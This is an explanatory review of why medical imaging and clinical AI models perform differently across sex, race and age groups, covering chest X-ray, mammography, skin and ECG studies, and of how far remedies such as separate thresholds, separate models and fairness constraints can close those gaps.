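The stage of disease has to come from something other than the image, such as a biopsy. If a radiologist judged the stage from the same X-ray, dense tissue could make an advanced disease look early, and matching on stage would hide the effect of density.

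Giving the reference test to a random sample of patients is expensive but hard to replace. If only patients with suspicious scans receive the test, the data will still lack the cases that the scans missed. It may be unethical to give an invasive test to people who seem healthy, but following them for several years can reveal some of the disease that doctors overlooked.

Changes in clinical practice can provide stronger evidence than matching, because patients referred late may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and matching can't reliably correct for those differences. Suppose several clinics begin referring both groups at the same stage, while similar clinics keep their old policy. If the performance gap narrows only where the policy changed, late referral was probably part of the cause. If the gap stays the same there, tissue density or the scanner becomes a more likely explanation.

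## What explains the gaps found in medical imaging models

Researchers have tested the rival explanations most directly on chest X-rays. Two large public collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston, include patients' age, sex and race, so researchers can match patients, crop images or remove information from a model and then check whether a gap shrinks. Yang and colleagues had found only a correlation between gaps in such models and how strongly the models encode demographics. Studies that change the patients, images or features mostly point to other causes.

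### Matching the patients in the test set

In Boston, 16% of Black patients' scans show fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of white patients'. Black patients in both collections are also younger on average. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked how much of the racial gap comes from such differences. They trained a neural network on each collection and set its threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test scans so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence, and retested the same networks.

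The table shows the results before and after resampling. "No finding" is the label for a scan without disease, so a false positive for this label means the model classified a sick patient as healthy.

| Label and hospital | Group | True positive rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, Stanford | White | 79%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| No finding, Stanford | Black | 84%, 81% | 23%, 20% |
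| No finding, Boston | White | 75%, 74% | 19%, 20% |
| No finding, Boston | Black | 80%, 77% | 25%, 21% |
| Fluid, Stanford | White | 77%, 78% | 21%, 21% |
| Fluid, Stanford | Black | 71%, 72% | 16%, 18% |
| Fluid, Boston | White | 84%, 85% | 22%, 22% |
| Fluid, Boston | Black | 79%, 80% | 15%, 16% |

The gap in false positive rates for "no finding" disappeared at Stanford and shrank from six points to one in Boston. The gaps in true positive rates for fluid did not shrink.

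Both rates are calculated among people with the same outcome, so matching the prevalence of that outcome could not have changed them by itself. The improvement must come from a change in the mix of patients with each outcome, such as their ages or other diseases. Much of the "no finding" gap was therefore a class-conditional difference that came from which patients were in each group.

The training data seem to matter less, because the gaps stayed much the same when the team tested each network on the other hospital's scans. Black patients in Boston had a false positive rate of 25% for "no finding" whichever hospital had supplied the training data. However, more than three quarters of the scans in both collections come from white patients, so the two networks could have the same flaw.

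Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting fluid in Black patients. The Stanford results support this: the AUC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. The Boston network separated patients with fluid from those without it at least as well among Black patients (AUC 0.90) as among white patients (0.89), but it gave Black patients lower scores whether or not they had fluid.

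### Lower scores or poorer ranking

That pattern is common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine image encoders and 13 findings. An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numerical features. Each model applied a single threshold to all patients, and the team measured the gap between the racial groups on which it performed best and worst within each hospital.

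Such a gap is above zero even if a model works equally well for everyone, because each group's result is estimated from a limited number of patients. The team therefore calculated how large a gap to expect by chance. The gaps in the table are medians across the 117 models.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| AUC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
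| Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| False positive gap | 12 points | 6 points |
| False positive gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

When the team pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial gap in AUC. The hospitals had different proportions of each racial group, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison between hospitals.

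Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients' scans and 28% of white patients' scans. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in white patients. This pattern resembles the easier exam, where everyone in one group scored higher and a shared threshold produced different error rates.

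It is less clear why the scores are higher in one group. In 88 models, the gap in false positive rates was still significant when the patients compared were of similar age and had X-rays taken from the same direction. The encoder's training made little difference. The median gap was 9.2 points for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders trained on racially balanced X-rays, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights. But every model had a final classification step trained on the same unbalanced set of patients, so the study does not rule out training as a cause.

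It also does not show that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group. When Lotfinia and colleagues added enough noise to one group's scores to create an AUC gap of about 0.04, their test detected the gap only a quarter of the time. The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant AUC gap between age groups, and a shift in scores alone cannot explain such a gap.

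### Breast tissue and chest drains

One anatomical explanation for gaps between men and women is that breast tissue hides part of the chest on an X-ray. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used one scan per patient and trained models on data in which none, half or all of the patients were women.

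For a collapsed lung, the models had a higher AUC for men in the NIH data, even when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUC. An anatomical cause should favour the same sex in both datasets. A large gap appeared only in tests on NIH scans, whichever dataset the model had trained on.

Weng and colleagues then cropped the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They conclude that the main cause is something specific to each dataset, not breast tissue.

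*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* notes that breast shadows can also make it harder for radiologists to examine the base of women's lungs. The labels in these collections come from radiologists' reports, so cropping the images would not remove any resulting errors from the labels. Such errors could lower measured performance in women, but they would not easily explain why women did better in CheXpert.

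A follow-up by some of the same researchers found a more likely cause. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked at chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The models gave higher scores to scans with a drain, whether or not the lung was collapsed. Drains were also unevenly distributed between the sexes:

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
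|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A model that treats drains as a sign of disease will find sick men more easily in the NIH data. In CheXpert, it will raise more false alarms among men without a collapsed lung. Both effects fit the reversal between the two collections. When Olesen and colleagues balanced drains between men and women in the CheXpert test set, the difference in AUC was no longer significant.

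The difference in drains between groups is class-conditional, but it comes from treatment and affects performance only because the models learned to rely on drains. Two of the rival views are therefore partly right about the same gap, since the groups do differ in their features and a better-trained model could ignore this difference. Such a model would also be more useful, because doctors have usually diagnosed a collapsed lung before they insert a drain.

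The evidence is limited because the team had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert scans, and non-experts supplied some of those labels. Differences in patients' other diseases may also contribute to the gap. For atelectasis, where part of the lung loses air, the team found a similar pattern with heart-monitor wires but did not test whether the wires explain the gap between the sexes.

### Race encoded, but hardly used

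The fact that a model encodes race does not prove that the model uses it. Glocker and colleagues took a network trained only on everyday photographs and used its features to predict race from chest X-rays. The predictions were about as accurate (AUC 0.77 to 0.79) as those made with features from a network trained to detect disease (AUC 0.78 to 0.80). The photograph network was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race as a shortcut for diagnosis.

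Kim and colleagues used 230,697 chest X-rays from Boston to measure separately how foundation models (large networks that developers adapt to many tasks) encode patient characteristics and how much they use them. To measure use, they predicted each image feature from a patient characteristic with a linear regression, subtracted the prediction, and retrained a simple classifier on what was left. The fall in AUC shows how much the diagnosis depended on what they removed. They did this for ten findings and six of their nine models, leaving out three that had already trained on some of the same data.

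| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recognise than sex or race, but it mattered more for diagnosis because it often accompanies the findings the models were meant to detect.

Across all nine models, the average AUC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.069. This is far larger than the 0.0015 loss in overall performance, but the two numbers measure different things. A racial shortcut could in principle help one group and harm another while hardly changing overall performance.

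A more direct test is to remove race and see whether the gap narrows. In the six models, removing race reduced the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079. These results weaken the explanation that the classifiers use race as a simple shortcut. They do not rule out more complicated shortcuts, because a small neural network could still recover race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91.

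Kim and colleagues instead attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the findings appear and how common they are in each group. They infer this by ruling out other explanations, and did not measure how any disease looks in each group. The gap may be smaller than it seems. Averaged over models and findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. The 0.069 gap is larger because it compares the best and worst groups separately for each model and finding, and these are not always the same groups.

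Much of the rest could be chance. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a typical gap of 0.046 among four racial groups in the Boston data, although their groups and test patients were not exactly the same. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.069 gap runs from 0.027 to 0.183. An interval above zero is weak evidence of a real difference here, because a gap between the best and worst group can never be negative.

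### Groups that nobody recorded

A model's performance may differ more across other groups than it does across sex or race. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* looked for such groups using a model that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert scans. An algorithm sorted 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, based on the model's scores and on features from a general-purpose image network.

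Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters. Differences in prevalence, which ranged from 8% to 61%, could explain part of that range. They could not explain the differences in true positive rate (10% to 98%) or AUC (0.67 to 0.89), because neither measure depends on prevalence.

However, the method exaggerates some of these differences. Because the algorithm used the model's scores, it put many high-scoring images into one cluster. The model marked nearly everyone in that cluster as positive, so its accuracy there, 61%, was about the share of them who had an enlarged heart. The cluster's AUC of 0.67 was the only one that differed significantly from the rest, and a low AUC is unsurprising among images with similar scores.

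The clusters had more to do with how technicians took the X-ray than with who the patient was. The AUC was 0.90 when the beam passed from back to front and 0.85 when it passed from front to back, a direction that magnifies the outline of the heart. If one demographic group gets front-to-back scans more often, that will produce a performance gap between groups.

Scores shifted across the recorded racial groups in the same way that Lotfinia and colleagues found. The model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% in all patients, but its false positive rate was also higher for Black patients, at 11% compared with 6%. The AUC was 0.86 for both.

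### Where the disease itself looks different

Outside chest X-rays, there is better evidence that the disease or the surrounding tissue looks different across groups. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that classifies small regions of a mammogram as normal or suspicious. They tested it on 13,390 regions from 5,404 patients and used regression to separate the effects of race, age and breast density.

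The risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high in dense breasts, and 2.5 times as high in extremely dense ones, as in the comparison group. In a regression that included density, neither race nor age significantly predicted false positives. The model found 81% of architectural distortions, where the tissue is pulled out of shape, but about 94% of other types of abnormality. Groups that differ in density or in the type of abnormality would therefore have different error rates.

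The labels in this study record what radiologists considered suspicious. Only 175 of the test regions came from confirmed cancers, so the results measure agreement with radiologists more than cancer detection.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader across ethnic groups or levels of breast density. The system could still have worked better in some groups than in others. If dense tissue hides cancers from both the software and the reader, both can miss more of them and still perform alike.

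Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a neural network on brain scans from equal numbers of men and women, and it still performed markedly better for women. Mukherjee, Bajaj and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-dependent grey matter atrophy in Alzheimer's disease progression*, measured the volume of 82 brain regions in 332 people who were healthy, mildly impaired or had Alzheimer's. The volume differences between these stages were not the same in men and women. This class-conditional difference could explain a gap like the one in the neural network. But nobody has shown that the network's errors come from those brain regions, and the pattern could also arise if doctors diagnose one sex at a later stage.

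The evidence from skin images is mixed. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) selected training sets with different mixes of sex and age from 35,884 lesions. Gaps between men and women mostly followed the training mix, which supports the view that training creates them. But the models did best on younger patients whichever age group dominated the training data. This may be because lesions are harder to classify in older people, although the study did not test the cause. Both patterns changed when the team used images from other collections.

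Skin colour affects how inflammation looks. *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* (2025) describes eczema as bright red on light skin but violet, grey or brown on dark skin, where doctors can underestimate its severity. This is a clinical description and does not measure the effect on a classifier. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review of skin examination with magnifying instruments, warns that studies rarely report errors by skin tone, so it is hard to tell whether apparent differences come from pigment, the types of lesion, their place on the body, the camera or the choice of patients. In the models that Lotfinia and colleagues built to detect malignant lesions, no AUC gap between skin types was statistically significant, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.074 to reach significance.

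Models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, also show gaps between groups, and the causes are still unresolved. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025) tested a model that detects a narrowed heart valve. The model raised more false alarms among women than among men in every age group, so a difference in age alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

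*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025) reports that a model for detecting weak pumping of the heart was less accurate in older patients. It suggests this may be because older patients more often have abnormalities that do not point to a particular disease, and because the training data contained too many younger people, but the study did not separate the two causes. In *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a model for the same condition kept its performance when its training data was demographically unbalanced, so an unbalanced training set is not always enough to create a gap.

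### Label errors and severity

None of the chest X-ray studies can rule out wrong labels or differences in disease severity as explanations for the gaps. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and it makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the software's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the finding.

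Weng and colleagues found indirect evidence of labelling mistakes. Their models performed considerably better when the researchers chose a scan labelled as diseased for each patient who had one, instead of choosing a scan at random. They suspect that many scans labelled "no finding" show disease. For example, the labelling software could treat "no change from previous" as healthy even if the previous scan was abnormal. The effect was stronger in the NIH data, where the gap between men and women was also large.

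Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct wrong labels. In their Boston data, the false positive rate for fluid after resampling was still 16% for Black patients and 22% for white patients. Suppose the real rate was 16% in both groups, but a tenth of the white patients recorded as having no fluid did have some. If the model flagged 80% of those patients, the apparent rate for white patients would be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 22%. Label errors could therefore account for the whole gap, or for part of it if they were less common.

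Differences in severity could explain the other half of the result, the gap between true positive rates of 80% and 85%, in the same way as a different mix of disease subtypes. A model that finds 95% of large collections of fluid and 70% of small ones would find 85% of cases in a group where 60% are large, and 80% in a group where 40% are large. The labels record only whether fluid is present, so nobody can check this from the datasets. Matching patients by age does not guarantee that their disease is equally advanced.

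This doubt applies even to the chest drain result. If doctors insert drains mainly for larger collapses, balancing drains between men and women may also have made the two groups more alike in severity. The difference in severity could come from biology or late referral, and Jones and colleagues argue that one cannot tell which from the observed data alone.

Adjusting for severity can change the measured gap between groups. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* (2026) tested three AI models that estimate how much of the body a burn covers. All three made larger errors on dark skin. But the burns in those photographs were also larger, with a median of 6% of the body's surface compared with 2% on light skin, and errors grow with burn size. After the researchers adjusted for burn size, none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The study had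 only 29 photographs of dark skin, too few to show that the models worked equally well.

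## Whether the gap can be closed, and at what cost

A performance gap may be impossible to close even when its cause is known, and some remedies close it only by harming the group that the classifier served better. What a remedy can achieve depends on how the groups differ.

| How one group differs | Separate thresholds | Separate models | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its scores have moved up or down | Close the gap | Close the gap | Unnecessary |
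| Different features signal the outcome (a turn) | Leave the AUC unchanged | Can close the gap | Unnecessary |
| Its positives and negatives are closer together | Correct a badly placed threshold, but nothing more | The same | The only way to raise the best achievable accuracy |

The last row follows from Dutta and colleagues' Theorem 3 on new features. It also explains why rebalancing could not close the gap in Variant III of the bank fraud data, where the groups were already equal in size and fraud rate.

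### A threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the easiest repair because it doesn't require retraining the model. It fully restored accuracy in the easier-exam example, where one group's scores were all a point higher. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that if a decision-maker requires equal true positive rates, or equal false positive rates, the best rule is always one threshold per group.

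Requiring both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal lowers accuracy more. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, no pair of thresholds achieves this, so the most accurate solution makes some decisions at random. Each group keeps its best threshold, 2.5 for group 0 and 2 for group 1, but the university ignores the scores of a random 9% of group 1 and tosses a coin for each of them instead. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 93.3% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. Group 1's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 93.3%, with no gain for group 0.

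*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares three remedies for models that predict which patients will stop their opioid addiction medication too early. One sets a separate decision threshold for each group, one gives some training cases more weight, and one retrains the model under a fairness constraint. All three narrowed the gaps, but often raised error rates for at least one group. Separate thresholds helped a neural network less than they helped the other models, probably because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed few decisions.

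### A model for each group

Giving a model group membership as an input does not always let it learn a different rule for each group. In a linear model such as logistic regression, the extra input only adds a constant to one group's scores, which has the same effect as moving that group's threshold. Every other feature keeps the same weight in both groups, so the model cannot correct for differences between the groups in which weights work best.

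*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. A single feature perfectly predicts the outcome in both groups, but a high value indicates a positive outcome in the majority and a negative one in the minority. No linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate in both groups, even if group membership is one of its inputs.

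Dwork and colleagues propose training a separate classifier for each group, which they call decoupling. Their algorithm first produces several classifiers per group that label different numbers of people positive. It then chooses one for each group to minimise a joint loss, a formula in which the designer sets how much accuracy to trade for equality. They also define the cost of coupling, the most that using one classifier instead of separate ones can add to the error rate. They prove that it is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. It is zero for trees of unlimited size, because they can branch on group membership first.

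The worst case is rare, and separate models usually bring a smaller benefit. In the earlier example of two symptoms, they raise the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.92. In the Californian income records, Pfohl and colleagues found that a separate model corrected the smallest group's calibration, but adding an input did not.

The drawback of separate models is that each one learns from fewer people. Dwork and colleagues therefore let a small group's model use the other groups' data too, but with less weight. How much this helps depends on Δ, the most that one classifier's lead over another can vary between groups. If a classifier leads by 5 points in the majority and Δ is 10 points, it could lead by 15 points in the minority or trail by 5. According to their error bound, the other groups' data stop helping once the small group has n examples, where

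n ≥ (2 / Δ²) ln(2|C| / δ)

Here |C| is the number of classifiers the algorithm can choose from, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With a million classifiers and a 5% risk, n is about 3,500 if Δ is 0.1 but only 140 if Δ is 0.5. The majority's data is therefore less useful for a small group when the two groups differ more.

Attempts to close the gap on patient data have had modest results. *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models* (Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues, 2020) used data on 52,499 surgical patients at a hospital in St Louis to predict death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. Every type of model missed a markedly larger share of kidney injuries among women than among men, but raised fewer false alarms among women. Separate models for men and women only "somewhat improved" the disparities. The gap remained when sex was left out of the model, and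 when men and women with similar records were compared. That comparison was limited because 69% of the women had no match, partly since many operations are specific to one sex.

Separate models may not be able to close all of this gap. Kidney injury was rarer among women (4.8%) than among men (7.8%), and a difference in prevalence can produce this pattern even in accurate models. Tripathi and colleagues also suggest that the records lacked relevant information, such as finer details of the operation and patients' social circumstances, in which case the remedy is to add this information as new features.

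The law may rule out both separate thresholds and separate models. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid employers to use different methods, or even different weights, for different protected groups when hiring. But using group membership is generally acceptable in medicine, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to use age in credit scoring. In practice, people may not disclose their group, its boundaries may be unclear, and somebody has to decide how finely to divide the population. A designer could also use separate models to discriminate on purpose by choosing a bad joint loss.

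### Changing the inputs instead of the model

A hospital that buys a model from a vendor often cannot retrain it. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, leave the classifier fixed and alter the features of people in the worse-served group before the classifier sees them. They aim for a counterfactual distribution, a hypothetical mix of features that would make the gap as small as possible. To equalise miss rates, the method works as follows:

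1. Using data on the people the model will assess, estimate how each person in the worse-served group affects the gap. For someone with features x, this influence is

   ψ(x) = r(x) [1 − h(x) − m] / p

   where r(x) is the person's estimated probability of being a positive, h(x) is the classifier's decision (1 or 0), m is the group's miss rate and p is its prevalence. Likely positives whom the classifier rejects have a positive influence, and those whom it accepts have a negative one.
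2. Multiply each person's weight by 1 − εψ(x), where ε is a small step size, and draw a new sample using these weights. Repeat both steps until the gap stops shrinking. The final sample represents the counterfactual distribution.
3. Calculate the cheapest way to turn the group's real features into that distribution, given a cost for each change. The result is a set of probabilities for replacing one combination of features with another.
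4. Apply these random replacements to each new member of the group, and give the altered features to the original classifier.

In census data, a model for predicting high incomes missed 63.9% of high-earning women and 47.8% of high-earning men. The repair reduced the women's miss rate to 48.3% without affecting any men. The AUC among women fell from 0.895 to 0.880, so the improvement came from marking more women as high earners, not from ranking them better. In the COMPAS data, the same kind of repair narrowed the gap in miss rates between white and non-white defendants only from 13.7 to 8.8 points.

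Altering inputs cannot add information about the outcome, so it cannot restore separability. The repaired group's AUC fell in all six repairs that Wang and colleagues report. Altering inputs could in principle correct for a turn in how the features relate to the outcome, because it gives the group a different rule, but the procedure minimises a gap rather than maximising accuracy.

The repair also makes decisions harder to defend. To equalise miss rates in the census data, it has to raise the share of women whom the classifier treats as married from 18% to 23%. Users can block such changes by assigning them a very large penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the repair's randomness is a problem in lending, where a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer.

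If a gap remains even under the best counterfactual distribution, P(Y | X) must differ between the groups, so covariate shift alone cannot explain the gap.

### Training a model to ignore the group

Fair representation learning, unlike group-aware models, aims to remove information about a person's group. One network converts each case into an internal representation, and a second is trained to predict the group from it. Training penalises the first network when the second predicts correctly.

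Removing group information from a model's representation can destroy useful information if the outcome looks different in each group. In the earlier presentation shift example, half of each group is sick, but severe signs appear in 50% of group A and 28% of group B, so the signs are also evidence of group membership. If the signs are the model's only input, a representation that contains no information about the group must also contain none about the signs, and a diagnosis based on it is no better than chance.

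*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves more generally that fair representation learning cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. Effective means that the representation removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless means that it keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the outcome. A well-trained ordinary model keeps group information only if that information helps it predict the training labels. If the distributions are the same, the information also helps on the test data, so removing it is not harmless.

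The theorem does not establish how large the harm is, and Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray models lost little overall AUC when training removed group information. The theorem also assumes that ordinary training ignores useless information. A model trained on too little data may use such information, and removing group information could then help.

The paper's experiments covered 11 combinations of medical image dataset and demographic attribute, with 660 training runs. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, fair representation learning was either less accurate than ordinary training or about as accurate, for both groups in every combination.

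The researchers then damaged one group's training data in three alternative ways. They blurred half of its positive images, removed half of them, or labelled half of them as negative. They left the test images undamaged. Fair representation learning helped the disadvantaged group only when the damage was blurring, which simulates a difference in presentation, and only where the images strongly revealed the group. Where the images revealed little about the group, the method made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

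The success with blurred images depends on the blur disappearing at test time. That might happen if a hospital replaced an old scanner, but not if the difference comes from tissue density.

### Equality by making one group worse off

A gap also closes if results get worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is a natural result of maximising accuracy while requiring equality. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to equalise true positive rates therefore usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

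In the exam example, the miss rate at each group's own best threshold is 6.7% in group 0 and 2.3% in group 1. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate way to equalise these rates is to use a threshold of about 2.3 for both, which gives a miss rate of 4.6%. Raising group 1's miss rate does not help group 0, because the university could have lowered group 0's threshold without changing group 1's. Lowering it to 2 would give both groups a miss rate of 2.3%, but average accuracy would be 94.3%, compared with 95.1% when both thresholds are about 2.3.

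In cancer screening, the additional missed cases would be people whose cancer goes untreated. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore propose requiring a minimum true positive rate for every group, which developers can meet by raising the lower rate without changing the higher one. They also criticise reporting only the gap, because it does not show which group gained and which lost.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains and losses from eight fairness methods on tabular data, such as credit and income records. One method adjusts a model's decisions to narrow the gap between groups in both error rates. The table shows its average effect across 32 combinations of dataset, attribute and model. "Positive" means a favourable outcome, such as a good credit rating.

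| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| False positive rate, advantaged group | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| False positive rate, disadvantaged group | 22.9% | 28.7% |

The gap in true positive rates narrowed by 7 points, and more than 60% of that came from a fall in the advantaged group's rate. All eight methods lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate more often than they raised it, and did the reverse for the disadvantaged group. Applying the strongest method only to the disadvantaged group kept that group's gains without harming the advantaged group, and overall accuracy was similar. It also raised the share of people receiving the favourable outcome by about one percentage point, which is possible when assigning credit ratings but not when filling a fixed number of university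 places.

In image classification, closing the gap may not help the disadvantaged group. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, added a penalty for unequal error rates to training. A large enough penalty eliminated the gaps but substantially lowered the AUC in every group. Neither separate models for each group nor any other method they tested helped the worst-served group more than balancing group sizes in the training data.

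Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why this happens with large neural networks. Such networks can classify their training images almost perfectly, so every group's error rate on those images is already about zero. The gap appears only on new images, so a penalty for unequal error rates calculated on the training images does not measure it. The penalty can still make the network worse overall, since even random guessing gives equal error rates. In tests on photographs of celebrities, fairness methods lowered accuracy even for the worst-served group. Generating extra synthetic images for that group raised the network's accuracy on it.

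### What an institution owes each group

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves things in at least one respect even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite researchers who hold that nobody can adequately justify distributing prediction errors unequally. Dwork and colleagues accept that in some settings people might prefer a lottery to any inequity. Those who see less informative features as the injustice can add that unequal error rates harm people a second time, because an institution that has already recorded them badly then misjudges them as a result.

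This case is strongest when a decision distributes something scarce. If one group loses university places, other applicants get them, so a loss for the better-served group can be a gain for the other. By contrast, a missed cancer in one group does not help anyone in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare levelling down to achieving equality in public housing by abolishing it. They note that most egalitarians also value welfare and would reject such a policy, and conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in machine learning.

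Dwork and colleagues show where a concern for equality begins to reward harm. Let e₁ and e₂ be two groups' error rates, and let λ be the weight that a designer puts on equality:

loss = (1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|

If group 1 has the lower error rate, raising that rate by one point adds 1 − λ to the first term and subtracts λ from the second. So when λ is above ½, making group 1's predictions worse lowers the loss, even though group 2 gains nothing. When λ is exactly ½, the loss equals the higher of the two error rates.

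Minimax fairness means minimising the highest error rate of any group, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether it suits medicine better than equal error rates. Levelling down does not help a classifier meet this standard, but the standard still permits it. In the exam example, group 0's error rate cannot fall below 6.7%, so group 1's can be anything up to 6.7%. A stricter standard would give each group the lowest error rate achievable for it, which is 6.7% for group 0 and 2.3% for group 1.

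Jones and colleagues give a reason to accept such a gap: a disease that presents differently across groups may not be equally predictable in all of them. But even if a hospital gives women the best prediction a poor test allows, it could still owe them a better test.
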